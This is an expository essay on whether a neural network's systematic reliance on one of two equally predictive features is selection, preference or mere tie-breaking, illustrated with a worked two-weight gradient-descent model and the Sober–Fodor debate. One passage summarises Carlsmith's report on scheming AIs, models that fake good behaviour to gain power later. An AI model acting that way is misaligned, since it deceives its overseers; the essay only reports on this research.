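# Whether a neural network architecture's bias toward certain features is a preference of the training process

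## Two features that fit the training data equally well

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples that people have labeled with the right answers, measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the gap. After many rounds, the network usually does well on these examples and may also do well on new ones of the same kind.

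A feature is any property of the input that the network can use to reach its answer, such as the color or outline of an object in a photograph. Often more than one feature would work. Suppose that every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could label every photograph correctly using either the shape of the animal or the color of the ground. The two features are coextensive in that collection, meaning that they occur in exactly the same photographs, but a photograph of a cow on a beach would have the cow's shape without the color of grass.

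When two features always occur together in the training data, a network usually relies mostly on one of them, and someone who knows the network's design can often predict which. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that image classifiers came to represent color more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, when both features in a pair predicted the label perfectly. They describe this as a preference, but people disagree about whether that word fits. Some think such a regularity is enough to say that training selected for the feature, or even preferred it. Others think a mechanism broke a tie without pursuing any goal. An intermediate view is that a process can have a goal without having a mind, so long as it gets back on course after a disturbance.

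### Loss, gradient descent and architecture

*Introduction to Learning*, a chapter of an MIT textbook on computer vision, divides a learning algorithm into an objective, a hypothesis space and an optimizer. The objective scores how well the network does, and is usually called the loss when lower is better. A common choice is squared loss, which squares the difference between the output and the right answer, so an output of 0.7 when the answer is 1 gives a loss of 0.09. The hypothesis space is the set of functions the learner could end up with, and the optimizer is the procedure that searches it.

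For neural networks, the optimizer is nearly always some form of gradient descent. It computes the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and all the others stayed fixed. It then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, farther where the slope is steeper, and repeats. Each step is based only on the slopes at the current weights, without comparing other solutions, and the weights stop changing where the slopes are all zero.

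A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what connects to what, and which connections share a weight. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) compares two common building blocks. A fully connected layer lets every input influence every output. A convolutional layer combines only neighboring pixels and applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This suits photographs because nearby pixels tend to vary together.

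An architecture determines which functions are possible, and it can also affect which of them training finds. *Introduction to Learning* gives the example of a straight line whose slope is a single weight, and the same line with its slope written as the product of two weights. Both designs can produce the same lines, so they have the same hypothesis space, but an optimizer may treat them differently, and training them on the same data can produce different functions. A bias toward a feature is architecture-relative when it depends on the design, so that another design may favor a different feature given the same data. The training process consists of the optimizer, the architecture, the initial weights and the data.

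### A model with two weights

A model with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two weights, w1 and w2, is enough to show the effect. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the correct answer y is either +1 or −1. In the training data, x1 always equals y and x2 always equals 3y, so the model receives (1, 3) when the answer is +1 and (−1, −3) when it is −1. Either input alone determines the answer. Predictivity is how often a feature agrees with the correct label in the training data, and it is perfect for both features, which differ only in size.

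The squared loss on each training case is (w1 + 3·w2 − 1)², which is zero for the infinitely many pairs of weights that satisfy w1 + 3·w2 = 1. Some of these pairs appear below, with their outputs on a test case where the features conflict. The test case has x1 = 1, which went with the answer +1 in training, and x2 = −3, which went with −1.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Output in training when y = +1 | Output on the conflict case (1, −3) |
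|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/6) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 |
| (0, 1/3) | 1 | −1 |

For any perfect fit to the training data, the output on the conflict case is 2·w1 − 1, which can be any number because the data do not constrain w1.

Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. The slope of the loss is −2 for w1 and −6 for w2, because x2 is three times as large as x1, so a small change in w2 moves the output three times as far. With a step size of 0.01, the first step takes the weights to (0.02, 0.06), and the output for y = +1 rises from 0 to 0.2. The second step takes the weights to (0.036, 0.108) and the output to 0.36. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the output and its target of 1. Since the slope for w2 is always three times the slope for w1, the weights move along a straight line and converge to (0.1, 0.3), where the loss is zero.

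At that point the first feature contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the output and the second contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The ratio is nine to one because the second weight grew three times as fast and multiplies a number three times as large. In the conflict case the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it follows the second feature. This isn't a mistake by the standard of the training data, which contain no conflicts.

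A feature's availability is how easily a given network can extract and use it. Here x2 is the more available feature because its values are larger.

### "Preference" as a textbook word

A learning algorithm's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one solution when the data allow several. Teaching materials have long described it as a preference. In *Learning Issues*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Poole and Mackworth call a bias the "tendency to prefer one hypothesis over another". Notes for an MIT course, *Inductive Bias* (2004), describe a bias that "imposes a preference" on the possible hypotheses. Course notes from Washington State University, also titled *Inductive Bias*, define bias as any preference among hypotheses other than consistency with the training examples.

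Poole and Mackworth show why every learner needs a preference. Their agent P classifies everything as positive except the negative examples it has seen, and agent N does the reverse. Both classify every training example correctly, and they disagree about every other case. Both agents seem unreasonable, but neither makes a mistake on the training data, so the grounds for rejecting them must come from outside that data. The textbook uses "preference" for whatever decides between hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

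Used this way, the word "preference" implies very little about the learner. Gordon and desJardins quote an older definition that doesn't use the word. In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond strict consistency with the instances. The Washington State notes also define a learner's inductive bias formally, as a minimal set of assertions that, together with the training data and a new input, logically imply the learner's answer. For the training inputs of the two-weight model, it is enough to assert that the correct weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. Together with the data, this implies the weights (0.1, 0.3) and therefore the answer −0.8. The assertion doesn't rank anything, and the definition doesn't require the learner to have compared (0.1, 0.3) with (1, 0), which gradient descent never visited.

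Some teachers use "preference" more narrowly. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on decision trees, separates restriction bias from preference bias. A learner has a restriction bias if its hypothesis space excludes some solutions, and a preference bias if the space includes them but the search favors others. One of her examples is a learner much like the two-weight model. Its restriction bias is that it can represent only linear functions, and its preference bias comes from tuning its weights by least mean squares, which reduces squared error step by step. On this usage, gradient descent has a preference by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. We therefore can't settle the dispute from textbooks, but their terminology does explain why people in the field use the word so readily.

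Battaglia and colleagues also count both architecture and regularization terms as sources of inductive bias, although the two are rather different. Regularization terms are penalties added to the loss, for example on large weights, and they can reduce accuracy. Adding w1² + w2² to the loss of the two-weight model makes its training outputs settle at about 0.91 instead of 1, so the model fits the data slightly worse in return for smaller weights. Without the penalty, training sacrificed no accuracy. That looks more like tie-breaking, which settles between options that score equally and has no influence when the scores differ. In the stricter sense that matters for the dispute, a preference is a ranking that guides choice and for which the chooser gives up something else it ranks.

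### Sober's sorting toy

Philosophers of biology faced a similar problem earlier. Two traits may occur in exactly the same animals and spread together, yet biologists still want to say that one of them explains the spread. To make sense of this, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. There is selection for a trait in a population if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whether or not the trait causes the difference.

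His illustration is a toy that belonged to his son, which he described in 1984 (reprinted on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). A closed cylinder holds a stack of plastic discs with holes that get narrower from top to bottom. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and balls of the same size happen to have the same color. Shaking the cylinder sends the smallest balls, which are black, to the bottom. The toy therefore selects the black balls, but it selects for smallness, not for color.

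The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who denied that natural selection could support Sober's distinction, popularized another version of the toy. He replaced size with shape, so that the holes are round, some of the marbles are round and some square, and all the round ones are red. Only red marbles come through, but a green round marble would too if there were one, and no square marble can. A list of the marbles that passed can't settle what the device sorts for, because that depends on how its holes work.

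A trait can spread this way even when it is harmful. In an example from Sober's textbook *Philosophy of Biology*, zebras are fast or slow, and resistant or vulnerable to a disease. Speed and resistance both help, but predators are common and the disease is rare, so a fast, vulnerable zebra does better than a slow, resistant one. If the population contains only those two kinds, the fast, vulnerable zebras take over. Being fast and being vulnerable then have the same fitness because they occur in the same animals, but the zebras survive because they are fast and despite being vulnerable.

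The toy is an imperfect model of training. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that it works as a filter, letting some balls through and holding others back without changing any of them. Sober himself compares selection to a school class that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why all the children in the class read that well, but not how any of them learned to read. Training a network is at least as much like learning to read as like admitting children to the class, because it changes a single set of weights.

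Luque's own replacement for the toy comes closer. On a screen, each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one, and by the fifth generation there are 81 blue balls and 16 red. This is selection for being blue, even though no ball ever disappears. Similarly, both weights in the two-weight model grow, but w2 grows three times as fast. Anyone who speaks of selection in training still has to say what becomes more common. It could be a feature's share in the output of one network, or the share of networks that rely on the feature across many training runs.

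### Selected for, preferred, pursued

With these distinctions in hand, ordinary talk of a network's "preferred feature" turns out to cover three claims of different strength.

The weakest claim is that training selected for the feature. This is a claim about causes, so it requires showing which property of the feature caused networks to rely on it, not just that they do. This is easy to show in the two-weight model. If the scales are swapped, so that x1 = 3y and x2 = y, gradient descent from zero ends at (0.3, 0.1), and the first feature now supplies 0.9 of the output. The reliance is therefore due to the feature's scale. If x2 had stood for color in the original model, saying that training selected for color would have been as wrong as saying that the toy selects for black balls. Poole and Mackworth make the related point in *Limitations*, a section of the 2023 edition of their textbook,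 that which hypothesis counts as simplest depends on how one represents the hypotheses and the data.

Saying that training preferred the feature is a stronger claim. Sober's toy does not strictly prefer small balls, because getting them to the bottom involves no trade-off. If training ranks outcomes at all, it ranks them by loss. Showing a preference therefore requires a case in which the other feature predicts the label better, but training still produces a network that relies on the favored one, at a higher loss than it could have reached. Coextensive features cannot provide such a case, because every row of the table above has the same loss and tie-breaking alone could have produced any of them.

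The strongest claim is that training pursued the feature as a goal, an outcome that a system steers toward, correcting its course when disturbed. Describing something in terms of purpose does not always imply a goal in this sense. Biologists say that the function of hearts is to pump blood, not to make noise, though hearts do both. In *Philosophy of Biology*, Sober explains how evolutionary history can support this distinction. Hearts became common because they pumped blood, so there was selection for pumping and none for noise. This explanation does not require anything to steer evolution toward an outcome. Similarly, a person can accept that training selected for a feature, and even speak of the feature's function in the network, while denying that training had a goal.

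Supporting the goal claim would require intervening in training. A researcher would push the weights toward the neglected feature partway through, let training resume, and check whether the network returned to relying on the favored feature, ideally repeating the test with several different pushes. The push must leave the loss unchanged. If it raises the loss, a recovery may show only that training moves toward low loss, which nobody disputes.

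## The case that a systematic bias is selection for a feature

Selection for a feature is the most modest of the three claims, but even this one has been disputed. Fodor argued that natural selection never selects for one of two traits that always occur together. If he was right, gradient descent would seem unable to select for one of two features that always occur together.

### Fodor's frog and Granny's zinnias

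Fodor's *Against Darwinism* (2008) begins with a frog that snaps at flies. Frogs that do this eat better and leave more offspring than frogs that don't. Suppose that all the small black dots around the pond are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots then catch the same food, so both habits help the frog equally. Did evolution select for snapping at flies, or for snapping at black dots?

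If evolution selected frogs that snap at flies, and the flies are the black dots, then it selected frogs that snap at black dots. "Selected for" doesn't allow this substitution. Evolution could have selected for snapping at flies without selecting for snapping at black dots, even though the snaps are the same, so counting the surviving frogs doesn't show which one it selected for. Philosophers call such expressions intensional. "Believes that" is also intensional, because a person can believe that the Morning Star is Venus without believing that the Evening Star is Venus.

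Fodor says that we need counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if things were different, to choose between the two descriptions. For example, if evolution selected for catching flies, frogs that snap at every black dot should lose their advantage in a pond where most of the dots are air-gun pellets. But something has to make a counterfactual like this true, and Fodor can think of only two candidates.

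A mind can select for one feature and not for another that comes with it. In Fodor's example, Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, and the ones that sell best happen to have elaborate roots. She selects for price and not for roots, because she is thinking about price. Given that aim, she would switch to short-rooted zinnias if they started to sell better. She need not know anything about roots. Fodor adds that she could even be a robot without consciousness, as long as she selects with an end in view, which natural selection does not have.

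The other candidate is a law, since laws cover cases that have never occurred. Fodor doubts that there are laws about which traits win. Being green, for example, helps an animal on a green background and hurts it elsewhere. Matching the background hides an animal from its predators, but perhaps also from its mates. Fodor accepts that laws outside physics have exceptions. But he argues that a law that small animals beat large ones unless something interferes would be no better than the reverse, because the world is full of both small and large animals.

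The whole argument has five steps:

1. Selection for one of two coextensive traits requires true counterfactuals about what would happen if the traits came apart.
2. Only a selecting mind or a law of selection could make those counterfactuals true.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws of selection.
5. So natural selection does not select for one of the traits rather than the other.

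Fodor accepted that species evolved from common ancestors. He thought biologists explain traits the way historians explain battles. Napoleon may well have lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for his cavalry, but there is no general law that muddy ground leads to defeat.

Gradient descent has no mind either, and "networks favor color over shape" looks no more like a law than "small beats big" does, since another architecture may favor shape. An engineer picks the data and the loss, but her intentions can't settle what training selected for. Granny inspects each plant and decides whether to keep it, whereas the engineer leaves every step to gradient descent. She may want a network that recognizes cows by their shape and still get one that recognizes them by the grass around them.

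### Sober's replies

In a reply published the same year, Sober objected that Fodor had skipped over the causal meaning of "selection for". If no claim about selection for a trait is true, biologists are wrong to think that farm pests were selected for resistance to DDT, or moths for dark coloring. Sober took this as a sign that one of Fodor's premises is false.

He finds the weak point in Fodor's own discussion of the toy. Fodor agreed that the device sorts marbles by shape, and wrote that "what grounds the counterfactuals in Sober's example is the structure of the mechanism". A plate with round holes is neither a mind nor a law of selection, so the second step of the argument leaves out mechanisms like this one. Fodor replied that the mechanisms in nature are too varied for a general theory. That may be true, but in replying this way Fodor concedes that each mechanism can favor one trait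 over another that always accompanies it.

Sober also thinks there are laws of selection, and that Fodor missed them by leaving out the environment. One example, from the biologist R. A. Fisher, concerns a population that mates at random and in which raising a son takes as many resources as raising a daughter. In such a population, there is selection for producing equal numbers of sons and daughters over producing more daughters. This follows mathematically from Fisher's full set of conditions. Biologists call it a model rather than a law, but it is general and supports counterfactuals, which is all Fodor's argument requires.

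The dispute resumed when Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument into a book. Sober (2010) took up one of their examples in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. Someone who gets tipsy on scotch with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by drinking scotch without ice, and then ice water without scotch. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted this. Sober replied that biologists do the same with traits. They could muffle a heart's sound while it keeps pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the sound. If two genes always occur together in the wild, geneticists can disable one, then the other, then both, and see which of them affects reproduction.

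In replies written for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini insisted that they had never denied any of this. They accepted that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness and that scientists can discover it. But they argued that natural selection can't, because "it can't look inside, and it can't run experiments". In their view, it responds only to the correlation between a trait and fitness, which is the same for coextensive traits.

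This seems to require too much of a selection process. A plate with round holes doesn't run experiments either, and Fodor had granted that it sorts by shape. Whether a process selects for a trait depends on whether the trait affects the outcome, and the experiments show whether it does.

They also reply that if "there was selection for this trait" just means that the trait caused success, then it can't explain why the trait caused success, any more than being a bachelor explains being unmarried. They are right about that, but biologists usually want to explain why the trait is common today. The trait's effects on earlier generations can explain this without circularity. So the causal definition still works, provided that the effect it explains comes later than the cause.

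### Applying the causal definition to gradient descent

Sober's definition concerns organisms and reproduction. In training, the closest counterpart of having a trait is relying on a feature, and the closest counterpart of reproductive success is a low loss. With these substitutions, training selects for a feature if relying on it causes the loss to fall.

We can run a version of the geneticists' experiment on the two-weight model. The setup is the same as before, with x2 three times as large as x1. To disable a feature, we hold its weight at zero and let the other weight change.

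| Weights that training may change | Steps until the output for y = +1 reaches 0.9 | Weights at the end | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 only | 114 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| w2 only | 12 | (0, 1/3) | 0 |
| Both | 11 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0 |

Either feature alone can bring the loss to zero, whereas a ball's color in the toy does nothing to get it through a hole. By the translated definition, training selected for both features, but that doesn't explain why the second accounts for nine-tenths of the output.

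The model learns faster from x2 than from x1. After 12 steps, the loss is about 0.62 for the model that can use only x1 and about 0.009 for the one that can use only x2. Relying on x2 therefore causes a lower loss throughout training, although the advantage shrinks toward zero as both models approach a perfect fit. The earlier swap of scales showed that this advantage comes from the larger values of x2, regardless of what x2 stands for.

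The best candidate for what training selects for is therefore how available a feature is to this network. Fodor mentions a usage in which selection picks out organisms *for* certain of their traits. Similarly, training picks out a feature for its availability. "Training selected for color" is at best shorthand for saying that training favored the color feature because this network could use color easily.

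A bias can be selection for a feature even if the feature's availability also depends on the network. Selection in the toy depends on a relation too. When Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini contrasted the toy's inner workings with an animal's relation to its surroundings, Sober pointed out that a ball's size matters only in relation to the size of the holes.

Availability also has no influence without predictivity. If a feature as large as x2 agreed with the label only half the time, the slopes from the cases where it agreed would cancel those from the cases where it didn't. The average slope for its weight would be zero at the starting weights, so gradient descent would not change that weight.

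A feature that lowers the loss faster gains a larger share of the output at every step, and it keeps that larger share when training stops. The loss depends only on how good the fit is, but this still counts as selection under the causal definition because the feature's speed made the difference, whether or not anyone intended it.

Fodor's doubts apply less strongly here than in biology. He and Piattelli-Palmarini held that natural selection responds only to correlations. Both features in the model correlate perfectly with the right answer, yet their slopes differ. Each slope describes what would happen if only that weight changed slightly, so gradient descent computes a counterfactual for each weight at every step. This separates the features because each weight handles one of them, but the separation is less clean in a deep network, where a single weight may handle many features.

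In a draft of his paper, Fodor also objected that competition is central to Darwinian selection and that the toy has none, since it would sort a single marble just as well. Training does involve something like competition. When w1 is the only weight that can change, it grows to 1. When w2 can change too, w1 stops at 0.1, because w2 closes most of the gap between the output and its target and leaves little error to push w1 further.

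The model even follows a law of the kind Fodor thought was missing. Suppose that x1 is always a times y, x2 is always b times y, both weights start at zero and the steps are small enough for training to settle. The weights then end at a/(a² + b²) and b/(a² + b²), so the features supply the shares a²/(a² + b²) and b²/(a² + b²) of the output. If the sizes a and b are 1 and 3, the shares are one-tenth and nine-tenths. If the sizes are equal, each share is a half and training favors neither feature. Like Fisher's result, this law is a mathematical truth that states its conditions, and it holds for sizes that nobody has tried. Fodor's complaint about big and small animals fully applies to "Networks favor color over shape", because that claim leaves out its conditions.

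The claim is harder to test in an image classifier, because a photograph doesn't come with a number for how available its color is. If a researcher measured availability by which feature the network ended up using, it would be true by definition that the network uses the more available feature. A fair test needs a separate measure, such as how many steps the network takes to learn each feature when only that feature predicts the label. The two-weight model proves that selection for availability can happen, but not that availability explains the biases of large networks.

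### Selection in writing about AI

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses whether training might produce models that fake good behavior to gain power later. Some arguments for expecting this assume that training favors simple solutions, so Carlsmith asks whether stochastic gradient descent, which computes its slopes from small random samples of the data, "selects for simplicity". He considers two ways it might.

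In what Carlsmith calls the "contributors to reward" frame, simplicity improves the model's score because a solution that uses fewer weights leaves others free for other work. He finds this explanation the most convincing. In the "extra criteria" frame, training favors simplicity independently of any effect on the score. He cites work by Mingard suggesting that randomly chosen initial weights are more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one. If so, the bias exists before optimization for reward begins. Carlsmith says that he hasn't investigated this evidence in any depth.

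Only the first frame fits Sober's definition as it stands, because in that frame simplicity causes success. A bias in the initial weights would make simple functions common whether or not they performed better, much as some kinds of variant may be more common than others in evolution. Availability in the two-weight model fits neither frame exactly. It doesn't improve the final score, but it has no effect before optimization starts, since both weights begin at zero and only the slope of the loss changes them.

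Carlsmith also warns against what he calls trivial simplicity, where "simpler" only means "more probable beforehand". The claim that training favors simple solutions would then be empty, for the same reason that the claim about availability would be empty if availability were measured carelessly. He mostly uses a substantive notion, on which a solution is simpler if the network encodes it with fewer weights.

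That notion would not have predicted the outcome in the two-weight model. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1/3) each fit the data with a single weight, but gradient descent ends at (0.1, 0.3), which uses both. Carlsmith is similarly skeptical of predictions that ignore the path of training. For example, if training selected very strongly for simple goals and the path didn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximize hydrogen, just because that goal was the simplest.

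Some philosophers use selection to explain how a network's internal states could represent anything. They draw on teleosemantics, the view that what a mental state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on what it did in the past to get selected. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models can meet this condition because a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss during training. They acknowledge that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss, but they don't think the difference matters for teleosemantics.

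Their account has the same problem as the frog example. If every photograph of a cow also shows green ground, a state inside the network that responds to green ground and a state that responds to the shape of a cow would both lower the loss on those photographs. If a state's function is only its role in lowering the loss, that function doesn't determine which of the two features the state represents.

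In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe the same objection to teleosemantics, that biology alone doesn't seem to settle whether a frog has the concept of a fly or of a small, dark, flying thing. They leave the debate open and still use a functional theory to ask how a credit-scoring system could apply the property of being high-risk to a particular customer instead of merely mentioning the two together.

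Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a related objection of Fodor's against the claim that large models are converging on the structure of reality. Some researchers infer this from their finding that such models arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Landau and Keren reply that similar arrangements can't show what a state represents, because a state may correlate with many things at once. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution, and they recommend studying how the rest of the network uses the state.

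The causal account of training can supply part of what they ask for. Cow shape and green ground reach a network as different patterns of pixels, so the slopes can differ, and an experiment like the one in the table can show which pattern the network learned to use. But real grass and a perfect imitation would produce identical pixels, so no slope could distinguish them, and nothing in training could make a state represent one rather than the other. The same may be true of Fodor's frog, if a fly and a pellet look the same to it.

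### Why selection for a feature is not yet preference

Goldstein and Levinstein also write that evolution and training both create "a clear sense of a goal". Their argument about functions doesn't need this claim, and the case for selection doesn't establish it. If the case succeeds, it shows that training favored a feature because of its availability to a particular network. That is enough to say that training selected for something, even when the features are coextensive and no mind is involved.

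Granny does more than select. She would presumably accept weaker roots for a better price, and she would try to breed her best-selling variety back if it began to die out. The runs in the table show no comparable trade-off or recovery, because all of them reach zero loss and nobody disturbed the weights during training.

Fodor jokes that nobody explains how dropped objects fall by proposing a "Granny Gravity" who prefers a certain acceleration. The law of falling bodies supports counterfactuals without any such preference. The rule that divides the output in the ratio a² to b² does too, and it gives no more reason to attribute a preference to gradient descent than the law of falling bodies gives to attribute one to gravity.

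## The case that the bias only breaks ties

Someone can accept that training selects for availability and still deny that it prefers anything. On this view, two solutions had the same loss, some detail of the system determined which one training reached, and there is nothing more to explain. The arguments for this view come from philosophers who were mostly writing about evolution and everyday decisions, so they need some adjusting to apply to neural networks.

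### Regularities that nobody wanted

Fodor aimed his joke about Granny Gravity at Mother Nature, the Selfish Gene and other imaginary agents in popular writing on evolution. He says nobody marvels at how cleverly falling objects have "solved the problem" of falling at the rate they do, and asks why Mother Nature should be any different. In his view, genes have no preferences either, because they don't care about anything.

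In another footnote, Fodor comes close to offering a test. Intentions sometimes fail, so he asks whether Mother Nature could intend to select for a trait and fail. If nothing would count as such a failure, the word "intend" adds nothing to a description of what happened.

Training can fail to lower the loss. In the two-weight model, with a step size above 0.1, each step overshoots the target and lands farther from it than it started, so the loss grows without limit. It is much harder to say what would count as a failure to favor the second feature. Swapping the scales reverses the bias, but nothing in the training run indicates that anything has failed.

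One can hold this view without sharing Fodor's doubts about natural selection. In *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2009) defends Darwin against Fodor but still writes that evolution could not "care" less which of several correlated traits causes success, until one of them becomes a disadvantage. His example is a fox that is swift and has a smooth tail. Even if only swiftness helps foxes survive, smooth tails spread along with it.

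Fodor had extended his argument to learning by reinforcement, in which rewards make a behavior more frequent. Suppose that a trainer rewards a pigeon for responding to a green triangle, but not to shapes that are neither green nor triangular. The pigeon may have learned to respond to green, to triangles or only to the combination. In a shorter reply, *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, Harnad recommends showing the pigeon a green shape that isn't a triangle and a triangle that isn't green to find out which. Researchers test networks with conflict cases for the same reason.

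Harnad also imagines the psychologist B. F. Skinner smiling and nodding every time Harnad says "hence". Harnad would start saying it more often without noticing the smiles or the change in his own speech. A primitive robot wired to repeat whatever had earned a reward would change in the same way. Harnad holds that neither change involves an intention, even though he, unlike the robot, has intentions.

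So reward can produce a stable habit that nobody aimed at. But Harnad's reasons go further than the tie-breaking view requires. He thinks feeling, by which he means consciousness, separates real intentions from behavior that merely looks intentional. If preferring something also required feeling, no measurement of accuracy could show that training prefers a feature, and the dispute would be about consciousness. If a preference is instead a ranking that the chooser gives up something else to follow, experiments can still provide evidence about whether training has one.

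Harnad's foxes also differ from neural networks. Among the foxes, swiftness and smooth tails become equally common, as we would expect if they always occur together. In the two-weight model, the two features end up with very unequal shares of the output. Indifference alone can't explain that inequality, so people who hold the tie-breaking view need to explain what breaks the tie.

The fact that regularity is easy to come by also doesn't rule out preference, since Granny's choices at the flower bed are regular too. Harnad points out that breeders sometimes select for a trait without realizing it. To find out which trait they were selecting for, a psychologist would have to separate two traits and see whether the breeders still selected as strongly for one of them. If it can take an experiment to find even a person's preferences, we can't settle the question about training just by pointing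 out that gradient descent has no mind.

### Taking the left-hand can

Philosophers have long studied ties through the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that stands midway between two equally good haystacks and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. In a version from the medieval philosopher Ghazali, a man has to choose between two identical dates. Nicholas Rescher's *Choice without Preference* (1959–60) traces the history of the puzzle and proposes a solution.

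Strickland's *God's problem of multiple choice* sets out the three options Rescher gives the man. He can take neither date, take one by a procedure that favors it, or take one at random. Both ways of taking a date get him the same reward, but Rescher thinks only the random choice is reasonable. Strickland, who wants to know how God could choose between two equally good worlds, largely agrees. The chooser has already rejected starving, so he has a reason to let something outside the will, such as a coin, decide.

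Strickland contrasts the donkey with a robot that approaches haystacks and measures distances very accurately. If two haystacks are equally far away, the robot stays where it is. Neural networks can get stuck in a similar way. A layer consists of many small units, each with its own weights. If all the units in a fully connected layer start with identical weights, gradient descent changes them identically, so they remain copies of one another however long training lasts. Engineers prevent this by starting the weights at random, which is essentially Rescher's solution.

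But if random initial weights alone broke the tie between color and shape, as in a lottery, we would expect each feature to win in roughly half of all training runs. A bias that someone can predict from the architecture is more like choosing between two dates by a procedure that favors one of them, which Rescher considered unreasonable in a person. This is not a criticism of gradient descent, but it makes his solution a poor model for the bias.

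The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish picking from choosing in their paper "Picking and Choosing". By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when taking one alternative "is determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", and pick when they are indifferent but take one anyway. *The Concept of Picking* adds that a picker falls back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons", which fits gradient descent rather well.

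People often pick by a fixed rule. In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew describes a shopper who always takes the left-hand can from a row of nearly identical cans of soup. The shopper adopted this rule because the cans seemed equally good, but someone who watched a hundred of these purchases might infer a preference for left-hand cans. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser used such cases against the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose.

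*Decision-Time for the Donkey* (2013), a blog post about Rescher's essay, does not accept the distinction and complains that Rescher never defines preference. The post counts one option as strictly preferred to another if the chooser, offered both, does not choose the other. On this definition, always taking the left-hand can is a preference for it, and a network that always relied on color alone would prefer color. This definition may be convenient for proving theorems about choice, but any sufficiently regular bias would satisfy it, so it can't help decide whether the bias is more than a regularity.

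An observation in the same post supports the tie-breaking view. Rescher had allowed people to use their own minds as randomizers for unimportant choices, but the post notes that people who try to generate random numbers in their heads show marked biases. Presumably they don't want any particular number to come up, and they are even trying to avoid a pattern. A predictable bias can therefore coexist with having no preference among the options.

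The shopper's habit is a preference for the left only if the shopper would give something up to keep it. If the shopper would switch when the right-hand can was a cent cheaper, position was only breaking ties. A shopper who kept taking the left-hand can might still just be avoiding the effort of comparing prices. Pettigrew suggests that people may also follow a fixed rule because randomizing would take more effort. If effort is the reason, the shopper prefers convenience rather than the left.

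Some fixed rules for breaking ties do express a preference about the outcomes. Ullmann-Margalit analyzed the presumption of innocence as a way to settle cases in which the evidence is equally balanced. Pettigrew explains that the rule favors acquittal because we would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one.

An engineer who chooses convolutional layers for photographs also has a reason for building in a bias, but that preference belongs to the engineer.

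The comparison with soup is imperfect because the shopper's cans are equally good at the moment of picking, while the features in the two-weight model are equally good only at the end of training. Until then, the second feature lowers the loss much faster. A closer comparison would be a shopper choosing between two identical cans, one at eye level and the other on the top shelf, where it is harder to reach.

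A defender of the tie-breaking view can reply that squared loss doesn't depend on how quickly training reaches a solution, and that gradient descent never compares a fast solution with a slow one. This seems right, but it is also a reason not to call gradient descent "indifferent". An indifferent shopper knows about both cans and has no reason to choose one over the other. Gradient descent has not considered either solution, so calling it indifferent describes it in mental terms, just as saying it has a preference does. We can avoid both words by saying that the finished solutions have the same loss.

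### Bias in what is on offer

Perhaps the bias arises before selection acts. Selection can spread a trait only after some organism has it, and some traits arise more often than others. Biologists call it mutation bias when some mutations occur more often than others, whether or not they help the organism. In DNA, for example, swaps between the letters A and G or between C and T are usually more common than other swaps, although there are twice as many kinds of other swaps.

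Developmental bias arises when the way an organism grows makes some forms easier to produce than others. Adult centipedes almost always have an odd number of leg pairs. Their development hardly ever produces an even number for selection to remove, so the rarity of even numbers need not mean that they are bad for centipedes.

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) uses a bias of this sort to help explain why simple and symmetric structures are so common in biology. Such structures need fewer specific instructions, so more genetic sequences produce them. Suppose a sequence has twenty positions with two possible letters at each. If a simple form requires particular letters at five positions, one in 32 random sequences produces it. If a complicated form requires particular letters at fifteen positions, only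 one in 32,768 does. The simple form therefore arises about a thousand times as often, even if it has no advantage. Johnston and colleagues found a strong bias toward simplicity in protein complexes, RNA structures and a model of gene regulation, though they don't deny that selection matters too.

Mingard's work on random initial weights, which Carlsmith cites, applies much the same idea to neural networks before training begins.

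But the analogy with mutation looks weaker once training is under way because, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledged, gradient descent doesn't change the weights blindly. There seems to be no separate stage that generates changes before the loss is used to select among them.

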